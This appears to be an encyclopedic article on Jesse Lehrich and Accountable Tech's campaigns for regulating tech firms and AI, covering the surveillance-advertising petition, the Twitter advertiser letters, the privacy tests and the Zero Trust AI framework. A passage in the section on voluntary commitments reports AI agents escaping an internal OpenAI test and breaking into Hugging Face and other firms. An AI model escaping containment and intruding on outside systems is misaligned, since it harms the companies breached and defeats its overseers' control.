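# Jesse Lehrich and Accountable Tech's campaigns on AI accountability

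## From the Clinton campaign to Accountable Tech, 2016 to 2022

Jesse Lehrich is an American political communications specialist who co-founded Accountable Tech, a pressure group that campaigned for legal limits on large technology companies from 2020 until August 2025, when it announced that it was winding down. The group focused first on social media and began working on artificial intelligence as well in 2023. It co-wrote an AI policy framework that August, and in 2025 it opposed a plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

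The group's position on AI grew out of its dispute with social media companies. For most of that industry's history, the United States relied on self-regulation, in which companies set and enforce their own rules and face no legal penalty for breaking them. Lehrich thought this approach would soon harm the country a second time, with AI. In Accountable Tech's *Congress Is Falling Behind on AI* (2023), a press clipping on the group's website, he said that Congress's slowness to act on Big Tech "certainly undermines our ability to now grapple with something like generative AI".

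### Founders, money and politics

Lehrich was the foreign policy spokesman for Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. He was also on the team that managed its response to Russia's information warfare operation, according to his Tech Policy Press biography. In 2020 he and Nicole Gill announced a new group to press technology companies to fight "the proliferation of online misinformation, deception, and manipulation", according to *Twitter becomes Trump's latest enemy after it tags his claims as false* (Accountable Tech, 2020). Gill had led national campaigns on marriage equality, progressive tax reform and the Affordable Care Act.

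Lehrich's later role is less clear. The 2023 article on Congress gives his title as "co-founder and senior advisor". Accountable Tech's undated staff page, *About Our Leadership*, lists Gill as co-founder and executive director, along with three other staff members, but not Lehrich. He probably had an advisory role by 2023 while Gill ran the organisation. That would fit its press releases, in which Lehrich spoke for the group on advertising in 2021 and 2022 and Gill gave most of the formal statements from 2024 on.

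Accountable Tech called itself nonpartisan, but its political ties were to Democrats. Fox Business reported in *Clinton-linked dark money group targeted Twitter advertisers amid Elon Musk's takeover* that in December 2020 the group became a partner of Onward Together, the organisation Clinton founded after losing to Donald Trump, and that Clinton said she would help with grants and advice. Lehrich said at the time that working with "a diverse network of progressive partners" was essential to the group's mission.

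Its finances are only partly public. Accountable Tech operated under the legal umbrella of the North Fund, a progressive nonprofit in Washington that acted as its fiscal sponsor. Under that arrangement a project can work like any stand-alone nonprofit without giving the tax authorities its own financial information. The North Fund's president declined to name any donors when Axios asked for *Dark money fights dark money* (2021). Two funders are nonetheless on record:

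- The Omidyar Network, the foundation of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, confirmed that it had funded the group. The conservative Washington Free Beacon, in *Mystery Solved* (2023), first found $509,500 in grants listed for 2021 and 2022, then a single grant of $209,500 after it had asked for comment. A spokeswoman said the foundation had removed expired grants from its website, and that it did not direct the activities of groups it supported.
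- The Ford Foundation approved $200,000 in October 2023 for the Accountable Tech Education Fund, to build public pressure for AI governance.

These sums do not give the group's full budget, and they do not show that any donor chose a campaign. The group was still open to an obvious criticism, because it demanded transparency from technology companies while disclosing little about itself.

### The campaign against surveillance advertising

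At first the group mostly asked companies to regulate themselves more strictly. Its 2020 Election Integrity Roadmap set out steps that platforms could take before the November vote. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the group wanted social media companies to certify "Platform Poll Watchers" to police content, and Facebook and Twitter to switch off the algorithms that show trending topics.

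A year later, in September 2021, the group announced a petition asking the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, to ban surveillance advertising, which is targeted using personal data collected by tracking people. The petition's legal theory was about competition. In its release, Accountable Tech (2021) described a feedback loop in which an already enormous company can extract more data from its users, combine that data across its businesses and use the advantage to hold off rivals, which brings it still more users and data. The group argued that people pay for "free" services with their data and attention, so every further invasion of privacy is a price increase that would make them leave in a competitive market. Publishers lose advertising revenue to the platforms, then hand over data about their own readers by embedding the platforms'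 tracking tools. Advertisers have to buy through marketplaces that Google and Facebook largely run themselves.

The remedy was a bright-line rule, meaning a clear one that leaves little to case-by-case judgement. Under it, online platforms could not use personal data to deliver advertisements at all, though they could still match an advertisement to a search or to the page around it. Lehrich said in the release that the business model had also driven "a race to the bottom across the digital economy", because smaller firms had to track people to keep up.

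The FTC opened the petition for public comment on December 27, 2021, according to the law firm Hunton. Dozens of organisations, businesses, experts and lawmakers wrote in support, along with more than 2,000 individuals, according to Accountable Tech's *Dozens of Key Stakeholders Formally Urge FTC to Ban Surveillance Advertising* (2022). Two Democrats in Congress, Eshoo and Booker (2022), based their support mainly on the right to privacy. The advertising industry's trade body, IAB (2022), replied that a ban would "disenfranchise" several million businesses that find customers online, and denied that data-driven advertising limits competition. Other advertisers said a ban would put trillions of dollars of American output at risk, according to Next TV's *Advertisers to FTC*. That figure is hard to take at face value, because the proposal left search and contextual advertising alone. It was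 unclear how much tracking adds to the value of an advertisement and who keeps that added value. The Consumer Federation of America (2022) disputed that small businesses gain as much as the industry claimed.

In August 2022 the FTC took a step toward what the petition sought by issuing an "advance notice", which asks the public whether the agency should write rules at all. The three Democratic commissioners voted for it and the two Republicans voted against. Lehrich called it "a critical first step" in an Accountable Tech statement (2022). But the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022) covered data practices that harm consumers in general, while the petition had asked for a single prohibition on competition grounds. Industry groups told MediaPost that they would fight any rule in court. They argued that an agency may not settle a "major question"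 without clear instructions from Congress, and that limits on targeting violate the First Amendment because they restrict companies' ability to receive and share truthful information.

No court had to decide the question. In September 2025 an FTC agenda still referred to a "potential" rule on commercial surveillance, and the agency appears never to have ruled formally on the petition. Under the Trump administration, the agency has lost interest in such rules. According to the FTC's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities* (2026), Congress wanted the agency to act as "a cop on the beat" and leave rule-making to others.

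### Pressure on Twitter's advertisers

While the petition was pending, the group tried to influence Twitter through its advertisers, which didn't require a regulator to act. Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022, and in early May a coalition of 26 organisations led by Accountable Tech, Media Matters for America and UltraViolet wrote to the company's largest advertisers. According to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *26 groups call on Twitter's top advertisers to demand non-negotiable requirements* (2022), the coalition asked them to insist that Musk keep three standards, and to pull their spending if he refused. One was to keep accounts that Twitter had removed for egregious violations, including politicians' accounts, off the platform. The other two concerned accountability for algorithms and access for researchers.

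Musk completed the purchase in late October. On November 1 a larger coalition, which Accountable Tech organised with Free Press and Media Matters, wrote to the top 20 advertisers. In the letter, which Accountable Tech published, the coalition cited Musk's dismissal of the executive in charge of trust and safety, his threat of deep staff cuts and a rise in hateful posts. It asked the companies to hold him to his promise of a "welcoming and civil place for everyone".

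Fortune (2022) reported that Interpublic (IPG), which manages roughly $40 billion of marketing worldwide, advised its clients to pause spending on Twitter because of concerns about moderation. Later that month, half of Twitter's top 100 advertisers appeared to have stopped advertising there, according to Hubbard's *Twitter has lost 50 of its top 100 advertisers since Elon Musk took over* (2022). Those 50 had spent more than $750 million on the site that year. The count came from Media Matters, an organiser of both letters. Advertisers also had their own reasons to be nervous, and the figures do not separate the effect of the letters from the effect of Musk's first weeks in charge.

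Musk blamed the groups, writing on November 4, "They're trying to destroy free speech in America." Scott Walter, president of the conservative Capital Research Center, told Fox Business that they were "cancel culture incarnate". The complaint is legally weak, because the First Amendment restrains governments, and urging a company to stop buying advertisements is itself speech. It is stronger as a complaint about power, because the coalition wanted a few large advertisers, who answer to no voters, to use their money to decide, among other things, which politicians could speak on a major platform. The signatories had already argued in their May letter that Musk's version of free speech would itself "silence and endanger marginalized communities".

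### Testing Google's promise about abortion clinics

The group's third method was to check companies' public promises. On July 1, 2022, a week after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, Google promised that if its systems identified a visit to a sensitive place such as an abortion clinic, it would delete the entry from Location History "soon after". Location History is an optional log of a phone's movements. A separate setting, Web & App Activity, is on by default and keeps searches, including searches for directions, for 18 months.

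Accountable Tech's first tests appear in *Post-Roe, Google's Data Collection and Policies Could Endanger Those Seeking Abortions* (2022). In August, a staff member took a new Android phone with default settings from Cleveland to Pittsburgh and asked Google Maps for directions to a Planned Parenthood clinic. The query was still in her account more than 30 days later. This was a real risk to anyone a prosecutor might investigate, but it was not a breach because, as the group acknowledged, Google had promised nothing about searches. The second test came closer to showing a breach. On October 7 and 11, the group travelled to two clinics in Los Angeles with Location History switched on. Google's log did not record the clinics' exact addresses, but it kept routes that ended beside them and offered "Planned Parenthood" as a suggested location. The data was still there when the group published the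 report on November 29.

The group got similar results in Washington, DC, in March 2023, using two iPhones and one Android phone. Reporters from The Washington Post visited clinics in California and Florida and also found that Google did not delete the visits "in any consistent way", according to IAPP's *Google found to inconsistently delete location data for abortion clinic visits*.

The widest test followed in autumn 2023, with eight clinic visits in seven states. Accountable Tech's *As Google Rolls Out New Privacy Commitments* (2024) reports that in four of the eight, Google had removed the clinic's name from the map but kept the route. It kept the search queries every time. These results show that deletion was unreliable, but eight visits are too few for a precise estimate of the retention rate, which the group put at about 50%. Even if the visits were a random sample, four out of eight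 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 16% to 84%.

Google disputed even that. In *Google failing to scrub abortion access in location history, study claims* (2024), Malwarebytes quoted Marlo McGriff, a director of product for Google Maps, as saying, "We are upholding our promise." McGriff said Google's systems had not deleted the route because they had not detected a visit to Planned Parenthood. This is consistent with the wording of the promise, but it makes the promise nearly impossible to test, because Google can attribute any failure to delete to a failure to detect, and only Google can see which visits its systems detect.

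Accountable Tech then tried to have the broken promise treated as a legal violation. On January 18, 2024, it and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, filed a *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, Penalties, and Other Relief* (2024) with the FTC. They argued that Google had deceived its users, which the FTC Act forbids, and had violated a 2011 settlement that bars it from misrepresenting how it protects personal data. A company's voluntary promise can have some legal force in the United States because breaking it can count as deception, so a company that promises nothing, or promises vaguely, has much less to fear. Google had already announced in December 2023 that it would store Location History on users' own devices and encrypt any backups. Accountable Tech welcomed the change and credited its own advocacy, but warned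 that Google might not deliver on time.

### Testing Instagram's Teen Accounts

The group's last large investigation used the same approach on Meta, which owns Instagram. In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts, which by default have private profiles, limit messages from adults and filter sensitive content. For *Scary Feeds* (2025), which Accountable Tech produced with the youth coalition Design It For Us, five volunteers aged 18 to 22 posed as teenagers on new phones with new accounts. Four followed popular health, fitness or dieting accounts plus ten others on hobbies. The fifth, the control, followed only ten of the most popular accounts on Instagram. Each volunteer used the app for up to an hour a day for two weeks between March 10 and May 4, 2025, and logged anything that seemed "harmful, disturbing, or obscene", terms the group deliberately left undefined.

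| Result | Accounts or testers, out of five |
|---|---|
| Instagram recommended sexual content | 5 |
| Instagram recommended content on body image or disordered eating | 4 |
| Tester reported distressing experiences | 4 |
| Instagram recommended educational content | 1 |

Experiences varied widely. One tester flagged only two items in the fortnight and mostly enjoyed the app. The control account received the most sexually explicit material. This fits poorly with the group's hypothesis that an interest in health and fitness leads the algorithm towards sensitive content, but it is worse for Meta, because that account had followed little except celebrities and footballers.

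Meta told The Washington Post that the testers were biased and that some of what they flagged was unobjectionable (*Gen Z users and a dad tested Instagram Teen Accounts*, 2025). A spokeswoman added that the report identified only 61 sensitive items, less than 0.3% of what the testers had probably seen. But five people testing for 14 days makes 70 sessions, so 61 items is nearly one per session of an hour or less. For Meta's percentage to be right, each tester must have seen about 290 items per session.

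A better objection is that the testers were young adults who liked and saved posts as they normally would, which may have skewed their recommendations toward adult tastes. The Post's columnist Geoffrey Fowler repeated the test without liking or saving anything. His feed showed many alcohol and nicotine products, at times in one of every five Reels (short videos). Some protections worked in the original test. The accounts were private by default, and Instagram restricted who could message them.

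### State laws and federal preemption

Alison Rice, Accountable Tech's campaigns director, told the Post that voluntary programmes like Teen Accounts were not working as promised, and that the group wanted "age-appropriate design" laws requiring platforms to build safer products for young people. States were passing such laws. California had one, which opponents were challenging in court, and in June 2025 Gill celebrated another in Vermont.

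Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal privacy law. A bipartisan attempt in 2022, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, did not pass. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024 and then stalled. Meta announced Teen Accounts the day before a House committee was due to consider changes to that bill, though the company denies it was trying to avoid regulation.

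State laws are vulnerable to federal preemption, because under the Constitution a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can use preemption to replace many state rules with one national standard, which companies that operate nationwide tend to prefer. Congress can also block state rules and put little or nothing in their place, which was the danger for a group that had come to rely on state legislatures.

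## The case against voluntary AI commitments, 2023

Accountable Tech turned to AI in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT and competitors rushed to catch up.

### Lehrich on Congress and the AI race

Accountable Tech's website reproduces Lehrich's brief remarks on the subject with a year but no outlet or exact date. In Accountable Tech's *Congress has had a hands-off approach to Big Tech* (2023), he said the race that ChatGPT had set off "really underscores how far behind Congress is when it comes to regulating technology". He made much the same point on television, according to the one-line summary in Accountable Tech's *Jesse Lehrich on the Emerging Threats of AI* (2023).

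By saying that slowness on Big Tech "undermines" the handling of generative AI, Lehrich also implied that the old failure is a cause of the new one. He didn't explain how in the published quotation. One likely link is the lack of a federal privacy law that could have covered the personal data AI companies collect.

Some in Congress agreed with him. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and now had a duty to act on AI before the risks became real, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers suggest agency to supervise artificial intelligence* (2023). But social media and AI companies started from different legal positions. Section 230, a 1996 provision, generally shields internet companies from liability for what other people post, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told lawmakers he did not think AI companies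 could claim that protection.

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, saw a reason to wait. She said it was important "to have a clue about what to do before we do it" and thought Congress had enough time to work that out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023).

By autumn Lehrich had a different worry, that AI was "sucking up all of the oxygen" in Washington. In Accountable Tech's *Congress Has Found A New Silicon Valley Bogeyman* (2023), he pointed to three congressional hearings in one week with a government shutdown looming. The remark almost certainly dates from the week of September 11, 2023, when Congress held three AI hearings, according to Fox Business' *Josh Hawley says tech CEOs will 'absolutely' use AI to censor conservatives*. It is compatible with his complaint that Congress was doing too little, since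 holding hearings is not the same as passing laws. But the focus on AI left less attention for the limits on tracking that Accountable Tech was still asking for. Before that week's hearings, the group's communications director, Bianca Recto, warned senators that Big Tech's self-regulation "looks a lot like their own self-interest", as quoted in Accountable Tech's *Microsoft president and Nvidia chief scientist testify in Senate AI hearings* (2023).

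### What the companies promised

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

1. Test models for dangers before release, partly with independent experts.
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
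3. Protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model.
4. Encourage outsiders to report flaws, for example by paying bounties.
5. Develop watermarks or similar ways to identify AI-generated sound and images.
6. Report publicly on what models can and cannot do.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

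The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, and it named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among those. It covered no model already on sale, so a company whose next model only equalled GPT-4 had no obligations for it. In September the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

The promises had no deadlines and no penalties. O'Brien and Miller (2023), in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, reported for the Associated Press that some of the promises called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the systems or hold the companies to account. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect, so the arrangement was a stopgap until Congress or an agency acted.

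### Gill's response

Gill responded for Accountable Tech the same day. Lehrich does not appear to have commented publicly on the promises, so the group's position comes from Gill.

In Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023), Gill began by applauding the Biden administration and calling independent testing, watermarks, public reporting and more research on risk "important first steps". She offered this praise even though the group was then checking whether Google had kept its promise about abortion clinics.

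Then she argued that voluntary safeguards were "no substitute for comprehensive executive and legislative action", because Big Tech had so often said one thing and done another. That track record argument fits some of the seven companies better than others. The release called them all "major Big Tech companies", but Anthropic and Inflection were startups, and OpenAI had no history of running a social network. The lack of enforcement is a stronger reason for doubt, because it applies even to a company with a clean record.

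Gill's most demanding point was that companies should have to prove their products safe before deploying them. The first promise already included testing before release, but it let each company decide whether the results were good enough. Gill did not say what would count as proof or who would judge it. Those questions are hard to settle for a general-purpose chatbot, which people can use in ways its maker never tested.

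She was more specific about elections, and none of her requests there required Congress to act. She wanted the administration to enforce existing laws against voter suppression and foreign interference, and to make clear that deceptive AI advertisements break the Federal Election Commission's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation. She also wanted it to use the FTC's rule-making on commercial surveillance, which has never produced a rule.

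In early 2024, a political consultant used a cloned version of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* recounts how the Federal Communications Commission responded by applying a 1991 law against prerecorded calls made without consent. The agency fined the consultant $6 million, and the company that transmitted the calls faced a $1 million fine. Gill was right that regulators could act without a new statute. But this law applied because the fake arrived by telephone, and the fines came after voters had heard it.

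EPIC, the privacy group that later joined Accountable Tech in its complaint against Google, reacted similarly. In EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), deputy director Caitriona Fitzgerald welcomed the administration's effort but said voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech". She asked Congress and federal regulators for enforceable rules on fairness, transparency, privacy and civil rights. Unlike Gill, she did not mention elections or requiring companies to prove safety before release.

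Some companies, as well as campaigners, supported binding rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, backed a licensing regime for highly capable models on the same day, while O'Brien and Miller reported that some experts and smaller competitors feared compliance costs would favour OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Campaigners who wanted a law therefore also had to specify which one. Accountable Tech backed at least one specific bill that year, the AI Labeling Act, whose sponsors wanted people to know when they were talking to AI, according to Accountable Tech's *These lawmakers want you to know when you’re talking to AI* (2023). The bill was close to a compulsory version of the watermarking promise.

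### Whether the companies kept their word

Two years later, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford published the most thorough check, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Wang, Huang and their colleagues scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They used the commitments' own wording to break the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and gave a company a point for each indicator its documents showed it had met. Two of the researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team settled disagreements.

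The companies averaged about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, although Inflection scored only 37%. Google, whose record Accountable Tech had attacked for years, finished close behind the younger OpenAI and Anthropic, so the scores do not support a simple account of Big Tech acting in bad faith.

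The companies did best where disclosure also helped them sell a product:

| What the company's documents had to show | Companies that passed, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It reports its model's capabilities | 16 |
| It reports uses for which the model is inappropriate | 15 |
| It shares risk information with other companies | 9 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Its testing covers every risk named in the promise | 2 |
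| It empowers its trust and safety teams | 2 |
| It has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| It helps citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Watermarking had the highest average of any promise, 92%, but many companies passed only because they made no audio or image models. Among the eight that made such models, the average was 84%. Bounties and other outside reporting averaged 34%. Security for model weights had the lowest average, which Wang and colleagues give as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 67%, which caps the average at about 21%.

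A score of zero does not show that a company broke its promise. Only the sixth commitment required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some commitments were also a poor fit for several signatories that do little model development of their own. Scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

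The vague wording of the promises also made them hard to score. The two scorers agreed on 76% of their first judgements. The researchers call this substantial, but two people guessing would have agreed about half the time, because about half of all the final scores were positive. Trained researchers with a written rubric disagreed on nearly a quarter of the cases, so a company could easily defend its own reading of a promise.

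The study also cannot show whether the promises changed anything, because it has no measure of what the companies would have done anyway. An earlier MIT Technology Review survey, which Wang and colleagues discuss, relied on the companies' own answers. It found more progress on testing and watermarking a year after the announcement than on information sharing and public reporting. For most of these promises, Gill's charge that companies say one thing and do another remains unproven, as does the companies' compliance. The White House had set up no way to check whether the companies complied.

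### Voluntary practice as groundwork for law

One can support voluntary commitments without trusting the companies. Wildeford, writing from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, argued that regulators barely understand the technology, which makes good rules hard to write in advance, and that a bad rule can do lasting damage. Voluntary practice lets companies find out what works before a legislature makes it compulsory. Early airlines, for example, adopted safety standards through their industry associations, and those standards later became the basis of federal aviation rules.

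Promises can also matter in court before any new law exists. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and courts often judge what is reasonable by what similar companies do. Once most AI developers adopt a precaution, a developer that skips it is easier to sue. The results from Wang and colleagues suggest that this was still far off at the end of 2024. If only one company in 16 discloses a programme against insider threats, a plaintiff will struggle to show that such programmes are normal.

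Wildeford also described the weaknesses of voluntary commitments. A company can drop a promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Google did in 2025 when it removed its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Competition makes this worse, because a company's precautions can cause it to fall behind careless rivals, even if all of them would prefer that everyone be careful. Aviation had decades to turn habits into rules, but there may not be that much time with AI. Wildeford concluded that the promises were worth having but would probably have to become law.

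That last step has mostly failed at the federal level. Altman urged lawmakers to regulate AI at a 2023 hearing, but by 2025 he and other industry leaders had changed their approach, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025). Axios' *AI oversight gap could leave a lasting legacy* (June 2026) described Congress as on track to repeat its long failure to regulate technology, which is close to what Lehrich predicted three years earlier.

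Biden's executive order on AI, the executive action Gill had asked for, did not survive the change of administration either. Brookings' *How Congress can secure Biden’s AI legacy* had warned that without action by Congress, Biden's AI policies might be unenforceable and last only until the next president. The voluntary commitments remained in place because nobody had formally withdrawn them.

Both sides could cite events in 2026. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm. OpenAI published an account in which it called the episode a "warning shot". Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. In response to the breach, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions it had previously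 missed. Meta made a similar disclosure in August. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, Slabe (2026) cites these events to argue for a new corporate criminal offence, and points out that they are only the incidents the public knows about.

The disclosures show that a norm influenced companies, since one company's report led another to look for problems and admit them. But Anthropic found its intrusions only because it went back and looked. Gill's 2023 formula, a duty to prove a product safe before deployment, would not have prevented the damage to Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents caused it during a safety evaluation, the kind of work the first White House promise called for.

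## The Zero Trust AI Governance framework, August 2023

On August 10, 2023, less than three weeks after the White House announced the voluntary commitments, Accountable Tech published the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework*, a set of rules it wanted governments to impose instead. It produced the framework with EPIC and the AI Now Institute, a research centre that studies the power of AI companies. The framework has three principles: enforce existing laws now, adopt bright-line rules, and make companies prove that their AI systems are not harmful.

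The next day, the hacker convention DEF CON was due to open a "red teaming" event, in which members of the public would attack AI models to find their flaws. The companies had agreed to take part at the White House's urging. In its press release, Accountable Tech (2023) called the event the largest of its kind ever and offered the framework as an "antidote to self-regulation".

The name comes from computer security, where a "zero trust" system trusts no user or component by default. Ben Winters, a lawyer at EPIC, said the groups wanted to "flip the premise that companies can and should be trusted" to regulate themselves, according to CyberScoop's *Tech advocacy groups want a zero-trust framework to protect the public*.

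Lehrich presented the framework to the public, but his part in writing it is undocumented. The PDF edition, AI Now Institute's *Zero Trust AI Governance* (2023), names no individual authors, and CyberScoop identifies only Winters as an author. Speaking for Accountable Tech in the release, Lehrich rejected the idea that AI is too complex and fast-moving to regulate. He also explained the proposals in The Verge's *AI companies must prove their AI is safe, says nonprofit group* (2023). He said the groups published in August because "the technology is evolving quickly, but new laws can't move at that speed", and because members of Congress would soon leave to campaign.

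The groups sent the framework to politicians and agencies, mainly in the United States. Pitt Cyber's *What We're Reading*, a list from a University of Pittsburgh institute, recommended it as a proposal that "holds nothing back". TheBlaze's *Left-wing dark money group pushes for AI regulations on 'unaccountable Big Tech'* was hostile to it. In November, former president Barack Obama put the framework on a public reading list about AI, as EPIC (2023) announced. He described the list as offering "a range of viewpoints", so including the framework publicized it without endorsing it.

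### Enforcing existing law

The first principle required little new legislation. Civil rights, housing and credit laws already forbid discrimination, whether by a person or a program. The FTC can already pursue false claims about AI products. Competition authorities can already act when a company forces customers to take one product to get another, or buys a rival for its data. The coalition wanted agencies to use these powers immediately, and accused industry leaders of calling for a new agency as a delaying tactic.

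"Zero Trust AI Governance" gave its strongest praise to the FTC's practice of making companies delete algorithms trained on illegally obtained data. The PDF edition links to two cases about children's data, one from 2022 against the company formerly known as Weight Watchers and one from 2023 against Amazon over its voice assistant, Alexa. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but deletion takes away what it gained by breaking the law. The remedy is harder to apply to a large language model, because if a small fraction of the training data is unlawful, a regulator has to choose between destroying a very expensive product and letting the company keep the benefit. The coalition did not say which it would prefer.

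In its fourth request under this principle, the coalition asked officials to make clear that Section 230, the liability shield for internet companies, does not protect generative AI, and to file briefs supporting people who sue over AI harms. Lehrich told The Verge that a bad restaurant review on Yelp differs from "GPT making up defamatory things". A user writes the review, while the company's own product generates the defamatory claims.

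Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to this effect in June 2023. More than a year later, *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024) still urged Congress to pass it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, no court has yet decided a case about AI-generated text on the basis of Section 230.

Opponents of new AI rules also point to existing law. *Artificial Intelligence*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that laws on fraud and discrimination already cover many of the abuses people fear from AI. Cato thinks this weakens the case for new statutes, while the coalition wanted to use existing law until new statutes arrived. The coalition's plan therefore depended heavily on who ran the agencies, and the FTC has since lost interest in the surveillance rules that the framework relied on.

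### Bright-line rules and the cloud ownership ban

The coalition distrusted complicated regulation almost as much as self-regulation, arguing that elaborate compliance schemes strengthen the largest companies, burden small ones and leave regulators unable to enforce the law. It therefore proposed, as its second principle, banning five uses of AI outright: emotion recognition, predictive policing, remote biometric identification (such as facial recognition in public places), social scoring, and the fully automated hiring, firing and management of workers.

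The framework would let companies collect sensitive data only when strictly necessary for something a person had asked for. It would ban the collection of biometric data in schools, workplaces, housing and hiring. It would also ban surveillance advertising, the target of Accountable Tech's 2021 petition.

The most radical rule would have barred dominant cloud computing providers from owning or having a "beneficial interest" in large commercial AI products. The coalition named Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it said had captured a $500 billion market. It cited American laws that separated railways, banks and telephone companies from businesses that relied on their networks.

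Under the rule, Google would have had to part with either its large cloud business or its own chatbot, Bard. Microsoft did not own OpenAI but had invested in it. Because the rule covered a "beneficial interest", Microsoft would probably have had to give up that investment, though it could have gone on renting computers to OpenAI. The rule would also have barred Amazon from having its own AI models, which it sold through its cloud service, and from holding the investment in Anthropic that it announced in September 2023.

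The coalition argued that this separation would slow a "toxic arms race" in which the three companies rushed out unsafe products. That part of the case is weak. Neither OpenAI, which set off the race with ChatGPT, nor Meta is a cloud provider, so both could have kept racing. AI developers cut off from cloud companies' money would have looked for other investors, who might be just as impatient.

The competition argument is better, because a cloud provider that sells its own AI has a reason to overcharge rival developers or make them wait longer for computing power. But the framework also has two milder rules for that problem, which would stop gatekeepers from favouring their own products and from using business customers' private data to compete with those customers. The coalition did not explain why these rules would fail without a forced sale. A ban on ownership is probably easier to enforce,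 though, because a regulator can see who owns a company more easily than whether it treats rivals fairly.

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) found deep public concern about the dominance of AI by the same companies, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, in a September 2023 survey of 1,006 adults.

### The burden of proof and the drug comparison

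The third principle would require a company to show that its product is safe before releasing it, whereas usually a regulator or an injured user has to prove harm afterward. The coalition modeled this on how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs. A drug company screens thousands of compounds, tests a few on animals and then asks the FDA for permission to test them on people. After three phases of trials, it applies to sell the drug, and FDA reviewers decide whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. About one in ten drugs that enter trials win approval. After approval, the company must monitor side effects and apply again if it makes a significant change.

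The coalition added that this was "not necessarily a call for a new 'FDA for AI'" and that AI rules would have to be faster and more flexible. Winters said the groups were not endorsing a new regulator. But the framework repeatedly mentions "approval", which some government body would have to give. Lehrich told The Verge that lawmakers would have to work out whether dividing the job among agencies would make the rules more flexible or bog down enforcement. The coalition did not resolve this question, which leaves a large gap in a plan that depends on government permission.

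### A hiring tool under the framework

Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications, scores each applicant and recommends 20 for interview. Under the framework, an employer could use the scores as advice but could not let the software reject people by itself. The vendor could not add a feature that judges applicants' moods from video, because the framework bans emotion recognition and also bans the use of biometric data in hiring. In most cases, the vendor also could not pass the applications to another company or use them for an unrelated product.

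These bright-line rules are less clear than they look. For example, a recruiter who approves 500 rejections with one click is technically a human decision-maker, and the framework sets no minimum for how much thought a person must give to each case.

Before selling the tool, the vendor would have to:

- document how it looked for reasonably foreseeable harms, such as lower scores for older or disabled applicants, and how it proposes to reduce them;
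- show that the tool works as advertised, which here presumably means that high scorers do the job better;
- meet the five protections in the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which are safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and human alternatives.

Regulators could demand more tests or changes before approving it. A public version of the paperwork would then go into a federal database.

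Once the tool was in use, applicants would have to be told that they were dealing with AI, get an explanation of the main factors in the score, and have an easy way to complain. The vendor would report serious risks quickly. Every year, independent auditors with full access to the system and its data would check a public assessment of its effects on civil rights and privacy.

In this example, two of the coalition's aims conflict. To test whether the tool is unfair to disabled applicants, an auditor needs to know who is disabled, but that is health information, which the vendor may collect only if the service strictly requires it. The framework has no exception for bias testing. A legislature could easily add one, though it would make the rule slightly more complicated.

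### Proving that a chatbot is not harmful

The drug comparison is weakest for chatbots. The FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses.

Testing alone cannot rule out harmful answers. If testers try 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no harmful answer, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still give 100,000 harmful answers in that time. The estimate also holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, including those in which people try to get harmful answers.

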